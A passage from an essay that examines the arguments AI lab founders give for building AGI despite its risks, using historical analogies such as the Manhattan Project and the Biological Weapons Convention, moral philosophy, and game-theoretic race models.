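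Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, questioned whether the labs are in a race of this kind. He borrowed a model by the economist Chad Jones in which a society weighs the extra growth from AI against a one-time risk of extinction, and stops when the growth no longer justifies the risk. Barnett pointed out that the people who build a lethal AI would die with everyone else. So if they keep building, he argued, the most likely reason is that they think the risk is low or the benefits are high, not that competition forces them to. On this view, better evidence of danger might lead all of them to stop.

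Barnett is right that the builders face the same chance of death as everyone else, but the winning company's owners would gain far more than the average person. They may therefore accept a risk that most people would refuse, and they might also have to worry about rivals.

### Cloning, recombinant DNA and biological weapons

Sharpe replies that people have sometimes decided against a dangerous technology. His examples include human cloning and biological weapons, and others often add the pause in genetic engineering associated with the 1975 Asilomar conference. Each of these efforts at restraint worked or failed for reasons that apply only partly to AI.

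Human reproductive cloning is the clearest success in restraining a technology. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks, and in January 1998 the Council of Europe opened a treaty protocol that prohibits it. The United States never passed a federal ban, yet no birth of a human clone has been confirmed. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed one in 2002 but offered no proof. The biology is probably not the obstacle, since Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned macaque monkeys.

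Scientists held back from human cloning partly because few people wanted a clone. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried to clone a person could expect miscarriages and sick babies, followed by prison or disgrace. Infertile couples had other treatments, and no army or corporation stood to gain by being first. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from advances on the way to AGI, and governments see military uses for it.

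In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, defying a broad scientific consensus. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and the consensus survived, because the harm was limited to a few children. A norm against building AGI would be harder to rely on, because a single violation could be fatal if the founders are right about the danger.

The pause in genetic engineering began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into bacteria, and about spreading DNA from viruses that cause tumors. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and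 replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

This worked because Berg and his colleagues asked for so little. The pause covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted seven months. Few labs had the necessary skills, public agencies funded most of the work and could withhold the money, and nobody was selling a product yet. The scientists also expected to resume, and did. So the episode is good evidence that researchers can change when and how a technology develops, but it isn't evidence of whether they could give one up.

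Frontier AI is also developed by a small number of labs, whose own experts have warned of its risks. But private investors fund it, and it already has a vast market. When Musk and more than a thousand others asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading lab agreed.

The history of biological weapons best supports Amodei's pessimism. In 1969 President Nixon gave up the American program without waiting for other countries. Three years later governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine maker and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. The Russian government admitted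 the program in 1992.

The ban on biological weapons failed to stop the Soviets because it provided for no inspections, and because a plant that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. The United States gave up little by keeping to it. It already had nuclear weapons, and its officials considered germs unreliable on a battlefield and did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. None of them thought the ban would hand the Soviet Union control of the world, whereas an American president might fear that giving up AGI would hand that control to a rival.

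American restraint still mattered, even though the Soviet Union built biological weapons anyway. Nixon's decision helped bring about a treaty that most countries seem to have kept, and it prevented an open arms race that would have trained many more people to make these weapons.

Whether AI restraint would go the same way depends heavily on how easily a country could cheat. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that superhuman AGI is "far from inevitable" because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips it requires. He proposes that governments cap computing power by law, require developers to report how much they use, and have the caps built into the chips. A data center full of these chips would be harder to hide than a laboratory, because the chips have a traceable supply chain and use a lot of electricity.

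A fixed cap would weaken over time because, as described above, the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling. If it continues to halve every eight months, the cap will allow results after two years that would now take eight times as much computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering it. Amodei expects chip controls to hold autocracies back for a few years at most, because they would eventually make their own chips. Even Sharpe doubts that an immediate pause is feasible, and would start by getting governments to agree on the warning signs that should trigger one. Taken together, these cases suggest that governments could delay AGI by some years if they wanted to, but they give much less reason to expect that everyone would refrain from building it forever.

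### Technological determinism and the accuracy of missiles

Technological determinism is the idea that technology develops by its own logic and that society then has to adapt. The inevitability argument rests on the first claim. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a moderate version in a 1967 essay, "Do Machines Make History?" He argued that inventions follow a fairly fixed order because each one needs the knowledge and skills that came before it. As evidence, he cited cases of people making the same discovery independently. Amodei's remark about the transistor and fire is an example of this kind of determinism.

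A fixed order of invention does not guarantee that the next step will happen. Nobody could have built a supersonic airliner before the jet engine, but airlines stopped flying Concorde in 2003 and did not replace it. Heilbroner limited his claim to a particular period of capitalism, in which societies had set technical change free but had only rudimentary means of controlling it. His determinism therefore depends on weak institutions, which people can strengthen.

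Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, tested technological determinism against the history of American nuclear missiles, which seems to fit it well. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the missiles went from missing their targets by a mile or more to missing by about a hundred meters. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), which drew on interviews with many of the engineers and officials involved, MacKenzie concluded that institutions had created what looked like a natural line of progress.

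Engineers who built guidance systems, such as Charles Stark Draper at MIT, said confidently that they could make them much more accurate. Air Force officers who wanted to hit Soviet missile silos as well as cities needed that accuracy and paid for it. The money supported laboratories and specialists, who improved the systems. Each improvement made the next one seem likely and so easier to fund, and American and Soviet officials could each justify more funding by pointing to what the other side was doing.

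Civil airliners used the same basic kind of navigation, which tracks a craft's movement without outside signals. But airlines cared more about cost and reliability than about extra precision, and the accuracy of their systems leveled off. Since the physics was the same, the difference came from what customers expected and were willing to buy. MacKenzie described such a technological trajectory as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

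Amodei writes that he and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. These laws predict how much systems will improve if developers spend more, but someone has to decide to spend the money. Investors do so partly because they expect the trend to continue, and their investment helps sustain it.

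But MacKenzie's example may make AI look easier to redirect than it is. A few governments bought all the long-range missiles and could have canceled them. AI has many customers, so no single buyer could end demand for it.

### *The Compulsory Imaginary* and the language of inevitability

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) studies how company leaders make AGI seem inevitable in their writing. Barkett analysed two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's much longer "Machines of Loving Grace", first separately and then for what they had in common. He used critical discourse analysis, which looks at what a text includes and leaves out, how its wording frames the subject, and how these choices relate to the author's position.

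His title comes from the "sociotechnical imaginary", a term Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed for the visions of a desirable future that governments promote through science and technology. Barkett applies it to companies. He found that both men say they are not prophets but still predict the future at length. They present AGI as the next stage of human progress and mention risks without letting them change their outlook. The future they describe seems to require companies like theirs, but they don't mention revenue or investors.

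The claim about progress matters most to the inevitability argument. Altman describes a progression from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to a coming "Intelligence Age". Barkett argues that this makes AGI look like the next stage in a series and hides the fact that particular people decided to fund it. He also objects that Altman's summary of the research, "deep learning worked", omits years of disputes and enormous investments. This reading is fair, though Altman also wrote that the path ahead is paved with "compute, energy, and human will", which leaves room for people to choose not to build AGI.

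Barkett's evidence about Amodei is weaker. He relies on a passage in which Amodei says that democracy, the rule of law and Enlightenment values are "where humanity was already headed", if not inevitably then as a statistical tendency. Amodei thought AI could help people reach them sooner, which is different from claiming that AI itself was bound to arrive. Amodei's January 2026 essay, which traces the arrival of AI back to the transistor and fire, would have been much better evidence.

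Barkett concludes that the two essays are alike because of the position their authors share. He would expect the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic to tell different stories, since the companies compete and have different cultures. He concedes that imitation and common market pressures could explain some of the likeness, and that there is no comparable company to test the idea on. With only two essays, it is difficult to say how much each factor contributed. He also acknowledges that he has no evidence about readers, so he cannot say whether the essays persuaded anyone that AGI is inevitable.

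If Barkett is right, running a frontier lab leads people to call AGI inevitable, so such talk reveals little about why any one of them took the job. But Altman emailed Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable before he had that job, and gave this as a reason to start a lab. His position therefore can't be the source of the idea, though it may have given him reasons to keep repeating it, including the comfort of thinking that the outcome was never up to him.

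### How the belief can make itself true

Merton, who collected the multiple discoveries, also introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay. In his example, a rumor spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors rush to take out their money, and the bank fails. The rumor was false when it began, but the depositors made it true by acting on it.

The belief that AGI is inevitable could help bring it about. Barkett, drawing on earlier sociologists, notes that promises about a technology attract investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promises easier to keep. One person's belief could also strengthen another's, as OpenAI's founding shows. Altman thought AI was coming anyway and that Google should not build it first, so he helped start a second major lab. That gave people at Google, and later those who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, more reason to think AGI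 would arrive whatever they did.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a similar loop between countries. American AI companies warn Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else. Chinese officials who read and believe these warnings have reason to hurry to catch up or to try to stop the Americans, perhaps by moving against Taiwan and its chip factories. American companies can then cite China's efforts as proof that their warnings were right. Werner agrees with the companies that AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead, but thinks their warnings make a dangerous race more likely.

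Her reasoning is plausible, but she gives little evidence that the companies' rhetoric changed Chinese policy. She cites the $47.5 billion computer chip fund that China announced in May 2024, but it was the third in a series that began in 2014, well before the rhetoric she criticizes. She also presents the fund as a response to American export controls, which would have worried China whatever Altman or Amodei said.

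Pessimism about a slowdown can also be self-fulfilling. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, wrote in reply to Sharpe that people who call a moratorium unrealistic "make that more true". Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", but in the same essay he tells his readers, many of them policymakers, that substantially slowing AI is untenable. By the same reasoning, telling them this could discourage them from trying to slow it.

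Belief alone cannot produce AGI. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Governments funded the field because of such hopes, and cut the money when the results disappointed them. Researchers had confidence and funding but lacked fast chips and workable methods. A prophecy is self-fulfilling in Merton's sense only if it starts out false. If cheaper computing and rival governments would have produced AGI anyway, the founders who called it inevitable were right from the start.

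A founder in 2026 could think that the race began with a mistake and still face real competitors. The situation is like a bank run. One depositor cannot end the run by keeping his money in the bank, so even someone who knows that the bank was sound has good reason to withdraw once the others have panicked. The founders of 2015 had less of this excuse, because there were fewer competitors then and they were about to start another.

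Merton thought institutions could break such a cycle, and pointed out that American bank failures became rare after the government began insuring deposits. Depositors no longer had to guess what the others would do. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked for something comparable. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

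## The argument that someone worse would build it

A founder who calls AGI inevitable can say that his own choice changes nothing, but one who argues that someone worse would build it has to say that his choice matters a great deal. He admits that he is building something dangerous and claims that the world is safer because he is doing it instead of someone more careless or malicious. In Scott and Lyman's terms, this is a justification, not an excuse. Altman used both the inevitability argument and the "someone worse" argument in his 2015 email to Musk about building AI before Google did.

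In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the economist David Tan finds versions of the argument that someone worse would build AGI in three founders' statements. Amodei has said that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to have leverage over the industry's safety standards. Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman has described AGI led by the democratic United States as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Tan treats these as one argument, but Amodei's version differs because Anthropic could influence its rivals without beating them. Each founder's distrust of the others has a lot to do with how he sees himself, but the argument can be tested without explaining the distrust.

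### Glover's chemical weapons scientist

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (authorized Polish translation, Glover, 2003). He imagines a scientist deciding whether to take a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover thinks this argument is hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, even though few people would take it seriously from a hired killer. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the essay, Glover accepts that an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong.

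A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejects this reply, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of the scientist's choice must mention the substitute waiting to take the job. Once the substitute is included, asking about everyone in that position gives the same answer as asking about the scientist alone. Ignoring what others will do can also lead to disaster. A country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it would be best if all countries did, and its rivals might then destroy it.

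Glover puts more weight on side effects. A scientist who takes the job gives up the chance to do useful research and makes weapons work more respectable among colleagues who trust his judgment. If he refuses on principle, he makes it slightly less respectable, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects are small for an obscure scientist, and Glover grants that one with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept. They could be enormous for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. The founders' influence is closer to Russell's. When people known for fearing AGI start companies to build it, investors and young researchers may conclude that a conscientious person can do this work.

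One version of Glover's scientist comes close to making the replacement argument. He plans to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, so that the research goes worse than it would with a keener substitute. Glover worries that years of pretense would corrupt the rest of the scientist's life. The plan has a more basic problem for a founder, who can't work slowly. If his models fall far behind, he loses the customers, money and staff he needs to compete, so he can take a worse builder's place only by being about as fast.

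Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, objected to judging such choices by their results alone. In his best-known example, a traveler named Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one captive himself. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. Williams thought it wasn't obvious that Jim should accept, though he did not say that Jim should refuse.

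As Glover reports the argument, Williams thought it matters what part a person's own decision plays in bringing about an outcome. Jim's horror at killing expresses his sense of what he can live with. If he treats it as just an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's lives, he loses his integrity in the most literal sense. Glover compares this with a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, to the effect that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not with my help.

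Glover replies that people can reasonably overrule some of their moral feelings. Someone may recoil from experiments on animals and then decide, after thinking about medical research, that his first reaction was exaggerated. Williams's view also seems to depend on killing being worse than knowingly letting someone die, which Glover doubts. He thinks that a person who keeps himself morally pure while others suffer for it is too concerned with himself. He adds that we can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly.

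A founder who makes the replacement argument sides with Glover, but the founder's choice is much harder than Jim's. The captain has told Jim exactly what will happen if he refuses, the man Jim shoots would have died anyway, and shooting him puts no one else in danger. A founder has to guess what would happen without him, and his company may endanger people who would otherwise have been safe. Even someone who thinks Jim should shoot would need to know how likely these outcomes are before agreeing with the founder.

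### When joining the race lowers the risk

Suppose a founder cares only about preventing a catastrophe. To decide whether to start a lab, he needs to estimate five things:

- *m*, the chance of catastrophe if his own lab builds AGI first
- *o*, the chance of catastrophe if another lab does
- *q*, his chance of winning if he enters
- *a*, the risk he adds by making the race more crowded and so more hurried
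- *s*, the chance that nobody builds AGI if he stays out

If he stays out, the risk of catastrophe is (1 − *s*)*o*. If he enters and somebody is then certain to build AGI, the risk is *qm* + (1 − *q*)*o* + *a*. Entering therefore lowers the risk only if *q*(*o* − *m*) is greater than *a* + *so*. The left side is the expected benefit of replacing a worse builder. The right side is the added risk from speeding everyone up, plus the risk he would have avoided by staying out, since AGI might then never have been built.

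The numbers in the table are invented. In each row, another lab would carry a 25 percent risk, the founder has a 30 percent chance of winning, and his entry adds one percentage point of risk.

| What is true | Risk if he stays out | Risk if he enters |
|---|---|---|
| His lab's risk is 15%, and AGI comes anyway | 25% | 23% |
| His lab's risk is 15%, with a 10% chance of no AGI if he stays out | 22.5% | 23% |
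| His lab's risk is really 23%, and AGI comes anyway | 25% | 25.4% |

In the first row, the founder is right to enter. In the second, a small chance that AGI would not have come without him is enough to make entering wrong. In the third, he may still sincerely believe that his lab's risk is 15 percent, and so think he is lowering the overall risk by two percentage points when he is raising it slightly.

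If we start from the first row and change one number at a time, the founder should stay out if *s* is above 8 percent, *a* is above 3 points, or *q* is below 10 percent. He should also stay out if his lab is less than about 3.3 points safer than the others.

The argument is more sensitive to *s* than to *q*. Each extra percentage point of *s* weakens the case for entering by a quarter of a point, because it removes one percent of the whole 25 percent risk. Each extra percentage point of *q* strengthens the case by only a tenth of a point, because winning only lowers the risk from 25 percent to 15 percent. So a founder who makes the replacement argument usually also needs to believe something close to the inevitability argument.

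Amodei's point about leverage implies that *a* could be negative. If a lab's example made its rivals careful enough to outweigh the extra hurry it caused, its founder could lower the risk without winning. With *a* at minus one point, the risk after entering would be 21 percent in the first row and 23.4 percent in the third, so entering would lower the risk even if the founder had badly overrated his own lab. But he would have to show that his rivals took precautions they would not have taken otherwise, and that these reduced the risk more than the added competition raised it.

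The formula also treats all the other labs as one, but a new lab takes its researchers and customers from particular competitors. If it mostly weakens the second most careful lab, it improves safety much less than it would by weakening the least careful one.

### Why greater fear can mean greater haste

Tan's model shows how the replacement argument could drive a race even if everyone in it is afraid. In the model, two players can each deploy AGI. If the AGI is safe, the first to deploy it gets nearly all the benefit. If it isn't, both players suffer the same ruin.

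Let *V* be the value of safe AGI to the winner, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the harm to each player from ruin, and π the probability that the AGI is safe. If the winner takes everything, the expected value of going first is π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the expected value of letting the other player go first is −(1 − π)*D*. The expected harm from ruin is the same in both cases, so going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

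For example, suppose, again with invented figures, that *V* is 10, *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and π is 80 percent. Going first is worth 8 − 20 − 1, or −13, and going second is worth −20. Deploying brings an expected loss, but a smaller one than letting the other player do it. If ruin were ten times as bad, the two results would be −193 and −200, and the player would still go first.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of cases in which players deploy AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. In this example, AGI would have to be worth more than 26 to justify deploying it on its own merits, but any value above 1.25 makes a player want to go first. As the harm from ruin increases, the first threshold rises and the second stays the same, so the suicide region grows.

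Tan then supposes that each player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. He calls rushing ahead for this reason "benevolent preemption". The advantage of going first grows by *D* times the difference in safety. If the player in the example thinks its rival's AGI has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, going second is now worth −30, and the advantage of going first rises from 7 to 17. If ruin is ten times as bad, the advantage rises to 107.

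This explains why people who fear AGI might build it. In the model, those who fear it most have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan concludes that even a serious AI accident might speed up the race, because each player would fear the other's AGI more.

But the players in Tan's model can only go first or let the other go first. They can't both wait, which is like setting *s* to zero. If the player in the example could count on its rival to hold back, it could wait and get 0 instead of −13. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 RAND study, which models the choice before a race begins, finds that cooperation can be stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. His own model describes a race already under way, so it fits the founders' position in 2026 better than Altman's in 2015.

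The model also depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. If the two players shared the benefits equally, neither would gain by going first, so Tan recommends agreements to share them. His players are countries, chiefly the United States and China, for which total defeat is at least imaginable. So far, frontier labs have repeatedly overtaken one another without putting their rivals out of the race.

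### The unilateralist's curse

If two rivals each believe the other is more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* how mistaken judgments can lead to harm even when everyone means well. They consider cases where any one of several people can do something that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each person estimates its value to the world, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If publication would be harmful, each additional person makes it more likely that somebody will misjudge it and publish.

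In their example, the true value is one unit below zero, and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of one unit. One person deciding alone would go ahead by mistake about 16 percent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. Nobody in the model is selfish or generally optimistic, but whoever makes the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

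The model assumes that people's errors are independent, that one person's action is enough, and that the result is equally good or bad whoever acts. A founder making the replacement argument rejects the last assumption, since he thinks it matters a lot who builds AGI. But his estimate of how much safer his lab would be could also be wrong. Many people could have started a frontier lab. Those who did so because they expected to be safer than the others are likely to have had the highest estimates of their own safety, and those estimates will tend to be too high.

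The founders' errors are probably not independent either. They knew one another, and Amodei had read a draft of Altman's 2015 post. This weakens the curse, because people who share a mistake add few separate chances of making it. It also makes their agreement poor evidence that they are right.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their reasoning first. If they still disagree, each should assume that he is the most optimistic of them and ask whether he would still go ahead. In one of their calculations, a person should require an estimated value of at least 0.54 before acting if two people could act, and 1 if four could. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), their earlier working paper, offers a third remedy, following the group or the law in one's actions while keeping one's own opinion. No law in 2015 addressed whether to start an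 AGI lab, but a founder could have asked why other people who took the danger seriously, and could have raised the money, had decided against it.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to plans that need everyone's cooperation, because any one participant can spoil them. A pause in AI development is such a plan. Each new lab, however good its founder's intentions, adds another company that has to agree.

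*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that people should defer in this way, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who defied a consensus have sometimes been right, and a founder may reasonably think he is one of them. He still has to explain why his judgment of his own lab deserves more trust than his rivals' judgments of theirs.

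### The race against a German bomb

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms might make an enormously powerful bomb possible. He told nobody at first, but after war broke out he confided in colleagues in Britain because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that this triggered the British project, but that gives him too much credit. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out independently of him that a bomb was feasible and alerted the government in 1940.

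Rotblat described his reasoning in a 1985 article quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005). "I convinced myself", he wrote, that the only way to stop the Germans from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany. His argument differs slightly from that of the founders, who want to build AGI before the worse builder does rather than deter them, but both arguments depend equally on the worse builder being real.

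Leading scientists warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be two years ahead in building an atomic bomb, according to *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* (Quinn, 2014), an article for the US Army. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. In *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein says he thinks Compton's fear was genuine, but points out that it also served Compton's goal of speeding up the American project, and that Compton had seen no intelligence about the German one.

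Compton was right about what the Germans knew. They saw the same possibilities at about the same time, but they judged that a bomb would take a huge effort, that Germany lacked the resources for it, and that nobody else was likely to finish one during the war. In 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided not to make a bomb a priority and kept a modest program of reactor research.

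The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. It could easily keep track of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense.

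That November, the Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and soldiers, captured German research papers in Strasbourg. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. According to Quinn, he reached this conclusion eight months before the first American test. Goudsmit still wanted confirmation, which came when the Allies occupied Germany in the spring of 1945.

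Groves had a point, because failing to find a bomb project does not prove that there isn't one, and missing a real one could have been catastrophic. But by his standard, almost nothing short of Germany's defeat could have removed the reason to continue. Wellerstein notes that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything.

Rotblat left the project in December 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He writes that once it was clear the Germans had given up their own bomb project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". Other scientists had also joined mainly because of Germany, but they stayed. The reason they most often gave him was curiosity about whether the calculations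 would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

Rotblat's departure was probably less simple than he made it sound. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of his biographer, Andrew Brown, that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and the British had diplomatic reasons to remove foreigners from their team. His wife was also trapped in Poland. In a 1998 interview, quoted in a reader's comment on Wellerstein's post, Rotblat said he realized soon after reaching Los Alamos in early 1944 that his fear of a German bomb was unfounded, because even the Americans needed such an enormous effort. He stayed for most of the year in case the Germans found a shortcut.

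The scientists may still have been right to start. In 1942 they had good reason to fear a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on the weapon would have been a disaster. But their argument depended on the threat from Germany, and when that threat ended, nearly all of them found other reasons to continue. The project also helped create the next rival. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

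The founders' rivals are easier to see, since companies such as OpenAI and Google sell their models to the public. A founder might still misjudge how much worse his rivals are, or what a foreign government will do. Looking back after forty years, Rotblat could not promise that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

### The case for staying ahead of China

Altman and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the strongest national form of this idea, in which a country tries above all to build AGI before its rivals. According to the paper, the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly which country that is, and that some other country is racing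 or soon will be.

Proponents see a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the equivalent of betrayal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this model but change two of the payoffs. The table shows the payoffs for one country, and higher numbers are better.

| View | Its choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponents of racing | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Proponents of racing | Race | 4 | 2 |
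| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Race | 3 | 1 |

They assign a lower payoff to both countries racing because racing makes several kinds of disaster more likely. Even if AGI did what its builders intended, someone could use it to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a war to avoid defeat. Racing also undermines safety research. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a lab that would lose the race by stopping, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

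The first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the rest, which would make racing alone less rewarding. It might need a very large lead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centers before it got one.

Even with the revised payoffs, a country that could not influence its rival would still race, because racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. The case against racing therefore also needs the claim, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make, that holding back can make a rival less likely to race.

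They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the numbers show roughly how much influence over the rival is necessary. With these payoffs, holding back is better only if it reduces the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. If China has a 90 percent chance of racing when America races, American restraint would have to bring that below 60 percent.

A defender of racing can reply that China will race whatever the United States does. Most of the danger would then exist anyway, and America would add only a little to it by racing too, while making Chinese domination much less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race. They acknowledge that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, so even a small increase in the risk of extinction could outweigh the benefit of racing.

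Their main answer is that such certainty is unrealistic. They argue that countries were not racing to build AGI when they wrote in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers were publishing many frontier models for anyone to download. They cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported the idea that China was racing to AGI. If so, an American race could cause the Chinese race it was supposed to answer. They recommend agreements that each side can verify and enforce, and think that threats to sabotage a dangerous project deserve study, though these could lead to war.

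This evidence resembles what British intelligence had in 1943, when it correctly inferred from the absence of factories that Germany was not building a bomb. But either government could change course quickly, and China might win without racing. If American labs stopped, Chinese companies could reach AGI later through ordinary commercial development. An American founder who wants to stop therefore needs some assurance about what China will do afterward, as well as evidence that it isn't racing now.

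Even a good argument for keeping the United States ahead would not show that a particular founder should run a lab. If Altman or Amodei closed his company, other American labs would remain, and many of his researchers would probably join them. His company helps against China only to the extent that it widens the American lead or makes the leading American lab safer. It could also help China catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies can't yet prevent well-resourced governments from stealing their models, and that competitors can train their own systems on the outputs of models available to paying customers.

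## How people justify risky work to themselves

A founder could be right that his lab makes the world safer and still believe it mainly because it lets him keep a job he loves. If he is justifying himself in this way, his confidence is weak evidence for the inevitability and replacement arguments, but the arguments could still be right. Other people should therefore check them for themselves.

In *Rationalization is rational* (2019), the Harvard psychologist Cushman describes a closely related process in which a person acts, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopts them. Cushman thinks this can be useful because people sometimes do sensible things out of habit or instinct, and in making up a reason they may hit on a good one.

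The order of events is one clue to whether a founder adopted a belief to justify the work. Altman feared superhuman AI before he ran OpenAI, so that fear can't be an excuse for running it. His belief that nobody could stop AI is harder to judge, because he stated it in the same email that proposed a lab and may already have wanted the project when he formed the belief. Musk said in June 2025 that he had joined in after realizing that AI was happening anyway. He had been running xAI for two years by then, and his memory is the only evidence we have of which came first.

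It also helps to check whether a belief changes with the evidence. Rotblat left Los Alamos after the German threat faded, while most of his colleagues found other reasons to stay. When someone's reasons change but his conduct does not, the original reason probably mattered less than he thought, although sensible people also change their reasons when circumstances change. A founder can make his beliefs easier to test by saying in advance what would change his mind. Amodei partly did this when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would convince him.

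Founders could also apply their arguments to each other. A founder who thinks it is right to build AGI because his rivals are careless should accept the same defense from a rival who sincerely considers him careless.

### Cognitive dissonance

In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two things they know about themselves conflict. He thought they try to relieve it, often by changing a belief. A founder who thinks AGI might kill everyone but is building it anyway seems likely to feel this discomfort. He could relieve it by quitting, or by deciding that AGI is safer or more necessary than he had thought.

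Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, tested the theory on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next student, who was actually his assistant, that the tasks had been fun. Afterward, an interviewer who did not know which group a student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

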